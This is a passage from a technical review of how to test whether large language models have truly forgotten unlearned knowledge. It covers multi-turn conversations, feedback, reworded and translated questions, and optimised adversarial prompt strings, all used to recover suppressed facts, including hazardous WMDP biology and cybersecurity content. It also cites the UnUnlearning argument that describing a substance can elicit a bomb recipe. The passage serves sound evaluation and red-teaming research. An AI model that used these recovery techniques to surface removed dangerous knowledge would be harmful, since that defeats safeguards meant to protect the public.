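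PRISM, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, tries to provide both. It begins with a probe that labels the model's activations at one layer harmful or harmless. Training shows the probe the original activations and also copies shifted by a small amount in the direction that most increases its error:

$$z^{\text{adv}} = z + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(g)$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector, $g$ the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to $z$, and $\varepsilon$ the size of the shift. The probe therefore has to give the same label to activations in a small neighbourhood around each example. PRISM then freezes the probe and trains the language model until the activations for forget-set text fall well inside the region that the probe labels harmless. PRISM also uses an NPO-style loss and the sharpness-aware step, and removes the part of each forgetting update that would conflict with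 the retain loss.

In terms of the two-weight example, PRISM extends the protection from the point $f(x)$ to the points around it. That should help with a rewording whose representation is close to $f(x)$, and do little for a distant one. With PRISM, the multi-turn attack success rate fell to 0.196, about a fifth below the original model's. DOOR, a method built around training the model to refuse, has a rate of 0.188 in Yan and colleagues' table, although they describe PRISM as having the lowest rate in every attack. The gap is too small to rank the two methods. It is also unclear how much of PRISM's improvement comes from smoothing the representations, because the experiment that removed its components one at a time measured relearning instead. After 100 steps of relearning, word-for-word recall was 6.8 for the full method, 11.1 without representation smoothing and 16.7 without weight smoothing.

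These success rates are all weak evidence about forgetting. An automated judge that looks for harmful content can miss a supposedly forgotten fact in a harmless-sounding reply, and can count a harmful reply that contains no such fact. The multi-turn attack succeeded against the original model only about a quarter of the time, which left little room to show improvement. The original also refused 88% of the harmless questions, while plain NPO, sharpness-aware NPO and PRISM refused all of them. A model that refuses every question that sounds dangerous will have a low attack success rate whether or not it has forgotten anything. This makes the multi-turn result for sharpness-aware NPO more informative, because the attack succeeded as often as it did against the original even though the model refused so readily.

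### Reworded, composite and translated questions

Inputs can differ from the forget set without anyone attacking the model. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, asked an unlearned Llama-2-7B about ten forgotten TOFU authors in three other ways. They reworded the questions, turned them into composite questions that need two or three steps, or wrote them in a second language and requested the answer in English. Requesting English avoids the scoring problem in which a correct German answer, *Imker*, fails to match "beekeeper".

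Their own method, also called OFMU, is relevant because it contains a relative of the flatness penalty. It alternates between a few steps that increase the error on the forget set and one step that reduces

$$\ell_r(\theta) + \rho\, \|\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta)\|_2^2$$

The function $\Phi$ is high when the model does badly on the forget set and when the gradients for forgetting and retaining point in different directions. Here $\rho$ is the weight of the penalty, not a radius. The penalty favours parameters where $\Phi$ is flat, much as sharpness-aware training favours parameters where the forget loss is flat. Asif and Amiri add the penalty for a different reason, which is to keep later training on the retain set from undoing the forgetting.

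They report forget quality, averaged over three runs, for each kind of question. Higher is better.

| Method | Reworded | Composite | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Every method, including SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), did worse on composite questions than on reworded ones, and slightly worse still on translated ones. OFMU had the highest score in each column, but its lead over the next method was only 0.02 or 0.03, about the size of the variation between runs. Its penalty also did not make it less sensitive to the kind of question, since its score fell by 0.07 from reworded to translated questions, compared with 0.08 for NPO and 0.04 for SimNPO.

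The table would be more useful if it included the original questions. The scores in Asif and Amiri's main results can't be substituted, because they seem to be on another scale. NPO's forget quality there is 0.09 on the same ten authors. If the scales were the same, NPO would have forgotten reworded questions much better than the ones it was trained on. For gradient ascent, the discrepancy is over a hundred orders of magnitude. OFMU scores 0.14 in the main results and 0.38 in a test of its components. The table can therefore be used to rank question types by difficulty, but not to measure how much protection is lost in moving away from the forget set. It also has no sharpness-aware baseline.

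*SAUL* (2026) does test a sharpness-aware method on reworded TOFU questions, which it keeps out of the unlearning data. A language model rewrites each question once, with instructions to change the sentence structure and copy no more than three words in a row. One rewording per question is enough to estimate the average effect of rewording across many facts. The worst-case leakage for any one fact is the maximum over many rewordings, which a single rewording will usually miss. There can be a very large number of routes to a fact. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers 174 languages, reports that fewer than 20% of the alternative routes closed as fully as the one used for unlearning.

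### A conversation as a change to the weights

In the two-weight example, a new input was equivalent to a change in the weights. Since 2025, theorists have shown that something similar can hold in real language models when the new input is the old question with other text in front of it. This result applies to conversations, and it suggests a way to examine whether sharpness-aware training protects against them.

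Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer collects information from the whole input and passes a vector to a feed-forward layer. Let $h$ be that vector when the model reads only the question, $h + \Delta h$ the vector when a conversation comes first, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer. After the conversation, the layer computes $W(h + \Delta h)$. It would compute exactly the same from the question alone if its weights changed by

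$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta h)\, h^{\top}}{\|h\|_2^2}$$

because then $(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + W\Delta h$. This is the formula from the two-weight example, with $h$ in place of $f$ and a whole matrix in place of $w$. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same vector.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) established the equivalence in *Learning without training* and proposed that it partly explains how models pick up new patterns from examples in a prompt. Their proof covered a simple form of block. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to the kind used in Google's Gemma models, where the normalisation layers also need an adjustment. In tests on Gemma 3 and Falcon, the model with altered weights and no context generated the same tokens as the original model with the context. *A Simple Generalisation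 of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds results for other positions in the text and for deeper blocks.

The formula does not limit the size of $\Delta W$, whose length is $\|W\Delta h\|_2 / \|h\|_2$. For a rough estimate, suppose that $W$ leaves the length of a vector about the same and that a conversation shifts the attention output by 10% of its length. The implied update for one block then has length 0.1, ten times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues used. In a model with 32 blocks, a shift of 0.2% in each attention output would be enough for the total update to exceed the radius. A conversation that turns "carpenter" into "beekeeper" probably shifts them by more than that.

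The guarantee is approximate and holds only within the radius, but an update outside the radius need not cause a leak. Small talk about the weather also changes the attention output, most likely in directions unrelated to Kostrand. Relearning can also move the weights outside the radius, and sharpness-aware models still kept part of their advantage there.

There would be a gap even if every conversation stayed inside. The vector $h$ depends on the question, so each question gets its own update, while the worst-case forget loss allows only one change for the whole forget set. Write $\ell_i$ for the forget loss on question $i$ of $n$. Then

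$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_i(\theta + \delta_i) \;\;\ge\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta + \delta)$$

The left side, which describes someone who tailors the conversation to each question, can be much larger than the right side. Sharpness-aware training comes closer to the left side than its objective suggests, because the algorithm computes a new $\delta$ for each forget-set example it draws. It still averages over examples, so a few facts can remain vulnerable.

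A developer with access to the weights could improve on this estimate by measuring $\Delta W$ directly. Pan and Wang built conversations that share either the topic of the forgotten material or only the format of the test questions. Computing $\Delta W$ for each kind would show how the length of $\Delta W$ compares with $\rho$, and whether the conversations that bring facts back have the largest implied updates.

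## Testing with conversations

Suppose an unlearned model answers "carpenter" when a tester asks what Mirela Kostrand's father did for a living, then gives the correct answer, "beekeeper", four messages later. The conversation may have reactivated a fact that was still in the weights. Alternatively, the tester may have hinted at the answer by mentioning hives, or ruled out so many other jobs that the model was likely to guess correctly. Only reactivation shows that unlearning failed, so a conversation test needs controls for the other two explanations.

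| What the conversation does | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the fact | The tester mentions hives and honey | Hold the same conversation with the reference model |
| Narrows the options | The tester rejects "carpenter" | Work out what a guesser would score with the same feedback |
| Reactivates stored knowledge | The tester asks the model to think again | Use messages that contain no information about the answer, and compare with the reference model |

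The reference model controls for both supplying and narrowing, because it receives the same hints and feedback. If it reaches "beekeeper" as often as the unlearned model does, the conversation alone explains the result. The tester can hold a new conversation with the reference model under the same rules, or paste in the unlearned model's transcript and ask only the last question. Pasting can hide a leak, because the transcript includes any clues the unlearned model revealed, such as a mention in its second reply that the father worked with insects. A new conversation avoids this, but the reference model will make different mistakes and so receive different feedback.

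### When the conversation supplies the knowledge

Even perfect unlearning would not stop a model from using what it reads. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use their title for the process of putting knowledge into a model through the prompt after a developer has removed it, or when the model never had it. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the inputs that the developer wanted it to forget. They argue that an adversary can find a prompt for which

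$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

Their illustration uses six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs all six features for cats and zebras, so a user who describes a big striped cat gives it everything it needs to reason about tigers. In their more serious example, the model has learned chemistry but never encountered the word "bomb". The user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe.

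This argument is not backed by experiments, and it depends on the model reasoning well enough to combine the pieces of information. If it holds, the reference model would behave the same way, so no unlearning method could pass a test that counts this behaviour as a failure. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that preventing dangerous output also requires filtering the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to have limits too.

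They apply the argument only to dangerous or otherwise forbidden content, not to privacy, and a tester should make the same distinction. If the tester has to mention that Kostrand's father kept bees to get the answer "beekeeper", the model has revealed nothing about her family. In the bomb example, the user supplies a harmless description and gets a recipe. The unlearned model may match the reference model in both cases, but a model that gives out the recipe is still dangerous.

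A prompt can also supply knowledge without the tester intending it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information could be carried by Enhanced GCG, an automated attack that searches for a 100-token string to put before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. The attack recovered the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying those answers takes $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the string could hold them all.

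To test whether the string contains the answers or merely has room for them, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a string on that model. Putting the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string carried knowledge into the model. It may also have made a small model better at handling multiple-choice questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

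They found a related problem in TOFU. Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, got better at multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors after training on questions about others. The invented authors evidently have enough in common for a model to guess facts about one from the others. A conversation about five other TOFU authors might have a similar effect, and testing the reference model would show whether it does.

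Feng and colleagues recommend that testers supply as little information as possible and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may give the model. The amount is easy to calculate for simple feedback. Someone who knows nothing about a four-option question has 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that one option is wrong leaves $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so this feedback supplies about 0.4 bits. Even this small amount has a large effect on the score.

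### The guesser's score after feedback

Someone who guesses on four-option questions is right the first time on 25% of them. On the other 75%, the guesser learns that the answer was wrong, picks one of the remaining three options and is right a third of the time:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.50$$

A model that goes from 25% to 50% after feedback has shown no knowledge, because a guesser that always switches its answer after an error has the same expected score. If first-round accuracy is $a$ and the guesser switches on a share $c$ of the errors, the expected score is $a + (1-a)\,c/3$.

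Ordinary models don't always do as well as a guesser. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how often models corrected a four-option answer after being told it was wrong. A guesser choosing among the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time. The rate was 41.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 37.2% for Claude and 33.4% for GPT-4o, but only about 17% for Mistral and Llama. None of these models had undergone unlearning, so a low correction rate is weak evidence of forgetting unless the original model does better on the same test.

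Open-ended questions largely avoid the problem. If fifty occupations are equally plausible for Kostrand's father, rejecting "carpenter" raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 49.

### Asking the model to correct itself

Pan and Wang tested versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B unlearned on WMDP biology. They applied gradient ascent and NPO themselves, with and without a retain loss, and used publicly released RMU models. An instruction at the start told the model to answer with a single letter. After the first answer they tried three kinds of follow-up:

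- They told the model that its answer was wrong and asked for the correct letter. They did this only when the answer was wrong.
- They sent the same message but also removed the first answer from the options, so that the model had to choose among the other three.
- They asked the model to reconsider, whether or not its first answer was right.

The table gives percentages. "Switched" is the share of wrong first answers that the model changed after being told they were wrong. "Right of three" is its accuracy on the same questions with the first answer removed. The guesser's row is calculated.

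| Model | First answer | Told it was wrong | Switched | Right of three | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 99.8 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 58.1 | 67.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 17.6 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 97.5 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
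| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 29.2 |

With a score of 24.9%, Llama with NPO seemed to have forgotten everything. Once it learned which answers were wrong, its score rose to 69.7%, slightly above the original model's first-round score. The guesser's baseline accounts for about 25 points of that 45-point rise. The feedback doesn't contain enough information to explain the other 20.

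The original model did worse than the unlearned one at choosing among the three remaining options (48.9% against 60.3%), because each model chose again only on the questions it had first got wrong. The original got only a third of the questions wrong, and those were the ones it found hard. The unlearned model got three quarters wrong, including many that the original could answer easily.

For a fairer comparison, suppose that someone removes one wrong option at random from every question before the original model answers. It would still get its 66.9% right. On the other 33.1%, there is a one-in-three chance that the removed option is the one it would have picked, and it then gets 48.9% right:

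$$66.9 + 33.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.489 \approx 72.3$$

NPO's 60.3% is about 70% of the way from the guesser's 33.3% to the figure calculated for the original model, so most of the original's advantage over guessing remained. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the unlearned model's first answers were unrelated to how hard the questions were. On the cybersecurity questions, the Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent chose the right answer from three options 52.4% of the time, which is higher than the 48.9% that the same calculation gives for the original.

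The request to reconsider provides cleaner evidence because it contains no information about the answer, so the guesser stays at 25%. Llama with NPO rose to 47.8% while changing only 26% of its answers. The gain of almost 23 points means at least 88% of the changes went from wrong to right. Models don't normally benefit from such a request. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that accuracy fell when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback, and both original models in the table also did slightly or considerably worse. But Zephyr with NPO changed 1% of its answers and gained almost nothing, though it gained 11 points when the unlearning included a retain loss.

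Pan and Wang suggest that the request triggers additional reasoning that overcomes the suppression. That is possible, but the model could not reason in writing, because they took the highest-scoring of the four letters as its answer. Another possibility is that unlearning had mainly made the model favour one letter whatever the question. Several models in their experiments, unlearned in different ways, scored exactly 24.67% on the biology questions. A model that always gave the same letter would get this score if that letter were correct for 24.67% of the questions. A follow-up message might weaken the preference enough for the model to choose the stored answer.

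The cybersecurity results were weaker. Llama with NPO rose from 26.9% to 56.3% after being told which answers were wrong, while a guesser starting from the same score would have reached 51.3%. The original model scored only 40.7% on these questions, so there was less knowledge to recover.

### Five questions before the scored one

A user may also reach a forgotten topic after talking about something else. Pan and Wang simulated this by asking five questions, confirming right answers and giving the correct answer after wrong ones, and then asking a sixth question, the only one they scored. The first five were either biology questions from WMDP or sociology questions from MMLU, and each set came in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Both versions contained the same questions, so any difference in results between them must come from the format.

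| Model | No history | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, open-ended | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama, NPO with divergence penalty | 25.8 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
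| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr, NPO with divergence penalty | 25.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 24.7 |

The divergence penalty is a retain loss that keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original's. Llama with NPO gained 4 to 8 points, with or without this penalty, and the original Llama gained 2 to 7. With nearly 1,300 questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so gains of this size are unlikely to be noise. The tiny changes for Llama with gradient ascent alone could easily be noise.

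These gains are much smaller than those from asking the model to reconsider. NPO had lowered Llama's accuracy by 42 points. The biology history in multiple-choice format restored 6 of those points, and the request to reconsider restored 23. The request may have had more effect than five other questions and answers because it came just after the model had answered the same question.

The histories probably didn't supply the missing biology. Llama with NPO gained as much from sociology as from biology, and Zephyr with the divergence penalty gained 10 points from biology questions in multiple-choice format but nothing from the same questions in open-ended form. Pan and Wang also put the same five questions, with correct answers filled in, before every test question. With five multiple-choice biology examples, Zephyr with NPO and ordinary training on retained text rose from 24.9% to 37.9%, or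 about 165 more correct answers. Five correct letters contain at most 10 bits, far too few to specify 165 answers, although the wording of the examples might have helped a little.

A better explanation is that the history restored some of the model's ability to take multiple-choice tests. NPO had damaged far more than Llama's knowledge of biology, since its MMLU score fell from 57.4% to 27.7%, close to chance. After five multiple-choice sociology questions, the score rose to 35.8%, a gain of 8.1 points on general knowledge that nobody had tried to remove. The gain on the biology questions was smaller, at 6.5 points, so these results don't suggest that the history helped with the forgotten subject in particular.

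A model that gets better at taking tests still needs some knowledge to answer more questions correctly. Some of that knowledge may be ordinary biology, but WMDP has no reference model to show how much. The rest must be biology that NPO had left in the weights. In that case, the single-question score of 25% greatly exaggerated how much the model had forgotten, because the model could no longer show what it knew on any subject. Users can still get hazardous answers under this explanation, but a developer would learn more from the drop in MMLU than from the later recovery.

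Pan and Wang tested only multiple-choice questions, and choosing a letter is easier than writing an answer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, accuracy with the optimised string was 53.9% when they scored the letters but only 26.3% when they checked the model's written text. Pan and Wang's results are strong evidence that a single question underestimates the knowledge left in the weights, but weaker evidence that a user could get the model to explain that knowledge.

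### Little recovery and a rigid model

RMU looks much better in these tests. Llama with RMU scored 36.8% right of three, only slightly above the guesser, and neither the request to reconsider nor any conversation history restored much biology knowledge. But it kept the same answer in 82% of the cases where the user had just said that answer was wrong, which the original model almost never did.

The histories revealed a more serious problem. On general MMLU questions, RMU's results depended heavily on what came before:

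| Model | No history | After biology | After sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 57.4 | 61.1–61.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama, RMU | 55.2 | 22.95 | 60.9–61.2 |
| Zephyr, original | 55.2 | 54.5–55.8 | 54.6–56.3 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 54.3 | 25.3–25.5 | 53.7–55.4 |

The ranges cover the multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Llama with RMU scored exactly 22.95% after both versions of the biology history and after histories drawn from WMDP cybersecurity. A Zephyr model unlearned by gradient ascent on the cybersecurity material also scored 22.95%, without any history. As before, the most likely explanation is that these models gave the same letter to every question.

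A model's answers in a conversation depend on its activations for all the earlier text. Since RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous biology, a few questions about viruses can spoil the answer to a later question about geography. Running MMLU in the standard way, with each question on its own, would not reveal this.

Pan and Wang interpret the results as behavioural rigidity (unresponsiveness to instructions and feedback) rather than erasure. They found the same pattern when they increased the learning rate for gradient ascent and NPO. Recovery fell, but the share of answers that the model changed after feedback also fell, to nearly zero.

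Rigidity can hide knowledge. When Llama had unlearned the cybersecurity material by gradient ascent, feedback raised its score only from 24.8% to 30.9%, because the model changed its answer to just 9% of the questions it had got wrong. This test alone would have suggested that the forgetting was robust. But with the first answer removed, the model got 52.4% of the same questions right, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

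For RMU, removing the first answer uncovered almost nothing, so the evidence that knowledge remains is much weaker. After the sociology histories, Llama with RMU scored 61% on general questions but still only 28–29% on biology, which also gives little sign of remaining knowledge. We can't infer much from the biology histories about what RMU retained, because after them the model couldn't answer anything. They do show that it fails the original aim of unlearning, since a reference model could still answer geography questions after someone mentioned a virus.

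### Cues spread over several turns

*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result for its method, D2F. D2F identifies the sensitive facts in an answer, writes a replacement that leaves them out but keeps the rest, and trains the model to prefer the replacement. For example, if an answer in the forget set describes an author's father as a civil engineer, the replacement describes him as working in a technical field.

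Cong and colleagues chose 80 TOFU questions that involved at least two pieces of sensitive information and turned each into a dialogue that introduced the cues one turn at a time. The forget rate, which measures how often the model's answer omits the targeted knowledge, was 0.96 for the original questions and 0.95 for the dialogues. The model still answered retained questions, although the word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

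Cong and colleagues tested only D2F this way. Without results for the original model, it isn't clear that the dialogues could extract the facts from a model that still contained them. On 80 items, the difference between 0.96 and 0.95 is about one item, and the result is compatible with a true leak rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. The items also seem easier than average to protect, since D2F's forget rate on single questions was 0.89 across the wider test.

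The result doesn't contradict Pan and Wang, who used other unlearning methods, real knowledge and a different kind of conversation. Cong and colleagues' dialogues accumulated cues, but they describe no message that rejected an answer or asked the model to reconsider. D2F's replacements also invite follow-up questions, since a curious user who is told that the father worked in a technical field will ask which one.

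*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) uses a similar design, with prompts that simulate a short dialogue and gradually introduce a clue to the forgotten person. The design borrows from Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless-looking messages and escalates by referring back to the model's own replies. A dialogue written in advance can't respond to the model's replies, so a tester should include some conversations in which the next message depends on the last answer. The multi-turn test that Yan and colleagues ran on PRISM doesn't show whether such conversations recover forgotten facts, because it counted only harmful replies.

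### Running the test

1. **Write the histories.** Use questions from the forgotten subject and from an unrelated one, each in the format of the final question and in a different format. Include some dialogues that introduce cues gradually. Check that none of them contains the answer to the final question, and record how much they reveal about it.

2. **Vary the number of turns.** Pan and Wang always used five questions, so their results don't show how recovery depends on length. Lengths of 0, 1, 5 and 20 would give a first idea, with 0 as the ordinary single-question test.

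3. **Fix the feedback rule before starting.** Begin with a request to reconsider, which supplies nothing. Then tell the model when it is wrong, and finally remove its first answer from the options as well. A tester who can't control the options directly can repeat the question with three choices. With open-ended questions, reject the wrong answer without hinting at the right one.

4. **Score one final question per conversation.** Start a new conversation for each fact so that one leak can't help with the next. Search the earlier replies too, and report anything found there separately. Allow every model the same number of attempts, since extra attempts give a guesser more chances, just as repeated sampling does.

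5. **Run the controls.** Hold the same conversations with the original model and the reference model. If there is no reference model, calculate the guesser's score and rely more on histories and requests that contain no information about the answer. After each history, also ask some questions from the retain set.

A low recovery rate supports a claim of forgetting only if the original model produced the facts in the same conversations and the unlearned model could still answer the retained questions afterwards.

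## Testing with reworded questions

The wording of a question matters because gradient ascent and NPO lower the log-probability of one listed answer $a$ to one listed question $q$. That log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Every term in the loss depends on the exact question and on the exact words that come before $a_t$. The loss therefore penalises "beekeeper" only after "Mirela Kostrand's father was a". Suppose the model originally gave the opening word "Mirela" a probability of 0.9 and training lowers it to 0.0009. The whole answer is now a thousand times less probable, even if "beekeeper" is as likely as before at the end of the sentence. If the model opens with "He", it can still say that he was a beekeeper. Real training lowers the probabilities of many tokens at once, but the loss can fall a long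 way without lowering the probability of "beekeeper".

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU of a model producing an answer it was meant to forget. The forget set contains the answer "The author's full name is Hina Ameen." After unlearning with SimNPO, the model repeated most of the question, including the author's date and place of birth, and ended with "Hina Ameen". The paper suggests that when the model starts its reply with a different token, the rest of the reply can lead back to the forgotten answer.

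### How much probability is left

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, used several methods to unlearn two TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. Afterwards, the model still gave reworded versions of the right answers an average probability of about 10% to 17%. Rewording the question as well raised this by at most about one percentage point. The researchers conclude that existing methods erase only the exact expressions in the forget set.

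These figures alone don't establish that, because Wang and colleagues don't give the same measurement for the reference model. On reworded questions about the same two authors, the reference model gave the right answers a length-corrected probability of 15.5%, so some of the probability may come from grammar and guesswork.

Their larger, more informative test covers ten forgotten authors and gives the average probability of the right answer, again corrected for length, as a percentage. DPO here means training the model to prefer "I don't know", with a retain loss. PERMU is the method Wang and colleagues propose.

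| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| DPO | 87.1 | 65.4 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

All four unlearned models still favour the right answer to reworded questions far more than the reference model does, so they have clearly not forgotten it. They favour it even more when the question has its original wording. Unlearning was weak for both wordings, probably because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to preserve general ability. To measure the effect of rewording itself, they would also have needed the original model's scores on the reworded questions.

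The DPO result shows why testers should check the probability a model gives the right answers as well as its written replies. On the original questions, the DPO model gave the right answers a probability of 87%, although its replies alone suggested successful forgetting. They overlapped with the right answers slightly less than the reference model's replies did (36.6 against 39.6).

### Building a paraphrase set

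A paraphrase set contains several rewordings of the same forget-set question. Language models can write them, but they need strict instructions. *SAUL* tells its generator to keep the correct answer and the question type the same, to avoid adding or removing information, and not to replace a concept such as a profession or nationality with a related one. Without the last rule, a question about a father's occupation could become one about his education.

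The set should also vary the grammar. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* compared nine kinds of English rewording after unlearning with SimNPO. A rewording won a comparison if it gave the correct answer a higher likelihood. Rewordings that changed a modal verb (a word such as "can" or "might") won 68% of their comparisons, and those that changed subordinate clauses or the sentence type won 58–59%. Modal verbs came first in all three model families tested, but the test used only 28 questions. They had also won 78% before unlearning, so such questions may just be easier for the model. Even so, the set should include a question with a modal verb, such as "Can you tell me what Mirela Kostrand's father did for a living?"

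Next, the tester has to remove rewordings that change the question's meaning. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), which uses paraphrases to improve unlearning rather than to test it, filters them by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. This catches large errors but is less useful for small ones, because changing "father" to "mother" leaves most of the sentence intact but makes it a question about a different fact.

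A better check is to give a separate model Kostrand's biography, have it answer each rewording, and discard any question it doesn't answer with "beekeeper". The tester should then put the remaining questions to the original and reference models too, as in the conversation tests.

### Paraphrase chains and drift

In a paraphrase chain, the generator rewords its previous rewording rather than the original question. This can move the wording further from the forget set, but it can also move the meaning further from that of the original question.

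| Step | Question | Still the same fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What was the occupation of Mirela Kostrand's father? | Original question |
| 1 | How did Mirela Kostrand's father earn his living? | Yes |
| 2 | By what work did Mirela Kostrand's father support his family? | Yes |
| 3 | What work supported the family that Mirela Kostrand grew up in? | No, because her mother's work could also be an answer |
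| 4 | What was Mirela Kostrand's childhood like? | No, because the answer need not mention work |

This gradual change of meaning is called semantic drift. Each question in the table resembles the one before it, so a check that compares only neighbouring questions could accept the whole chain. Even if 95% of single steps preserve the meaning, only about 60% of ten-step chains do ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The tester should therefore compare every new question with step 0.

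One way is to ask a checking model whether any correct answer to the new question would also answer the original, and vice versa. This catches step 3, which the biography check would miss if the biography didn't mention the mother's work. When a question fails, the generator goes back to the last accepted question and tries again. The chain ends after, say, three failures in a row or at a length the tester set in advance. The tester asks the unlearned model each accepted question in a new conversation.

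A chain of rewrites might reach rewordings that independent rewrites miss. In the two-weight example, protection against small weight changes covered rewordings whose representations were within about 13 degrees of the direct question. If each rewrite turned the representation by 10 degrees, ten independent rewrites would all stay within that limit, however different their wording. A chain of five rewrites would end about 22 degrees away if the steps went in unrelated directions, and 50 degrees away if they all went in the same direction. The tester can also record the step at which the fact first reappears, which shows roughly how far the forgetting extends.

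It is unknown whether this happens in real models. No published work appears to have measured how much a paraphrase chain recovers from an unlearned language model, and the evaluations described here all use independent rewordings. Chains might do no better than these, because a generator might return to wordings it has already used, or an instruction to change as much as possible might get just as far from the original question in one step. A fair comparison would give the unlearned model ten accepted questions from a chain and ten independent rewrites for each fact, then count the facts that only the chain recovered. Researchers have also deliberately searched for wordings that restore forgotten answers, and *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports success from emphasising key words in the prompt.

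### Counting a fact as forgotten only if every wording fails

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, developed the most thorough of these evaluations. They used several language models to reword each question and another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each reply contained the right answer. They then calculated three scores:

- The paraphrase score is the share of facts that the model gives in response to at least one rewording.
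- The retained-context score is the same share when three randomly chosen questions and answers from the retain set come before each rewording.
- The worst-case score counts a fact as remembered if the model gives it in either test.

The test on RWKU, a benchmark of real knowledge about famous people, used nine rewordings per question and the model Phi-3 Mini. Measured accuracy on the forget set was 6–28% higher (apparently in percentage points) with the worst-case score than when each question was asked once, depending on the unlearning method. The original model's score was also 17% higher.

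The original model's score also rose, although that model had forgotten nothing. Any model that sometimes misses a fact will do better with more attempts, so part of the rise after unlearning comes from the number of attempts. The worst-case score also combines rewording with added context, and the earlier conversation tests showed that unrelated questions alone can restore some test-taking ability. The RWKU figures therefore show that single questions overstate forgetting, but they do not measure how much of the error comes from wording.

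Comparing each unlearned model with the original under the same worst-case test avoids the problem of extra attempts. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The third column is calculated from the second, and the last shows average accuracy on related questions the model should still answer.

| Model | Forget set, worst case | Share of the original's score | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
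| Original | 78.6 | 100% | 60.8 |
| NPO | 50.4 | 64% | 38.0 |
| SimNPO | 42.7 | 54% | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 22.1 | 28% | 40.4 |
| JensUn | 6.1 | 8% | 42.4 |

NPO left almost two thirds of the original score and lost more than a third of the accuracy on retained questions. JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, uses a bounded loss to train the model to answer "No idea". Its result is good evidence that forgetting can spread to new wordings, because the RWKU forget set consists of paragraphs about each person rather than test questions. JensUn was less effective when the number of people to forget rose from ten to twenty, with its worst-case score increasing from 6.1% to 16.9%.

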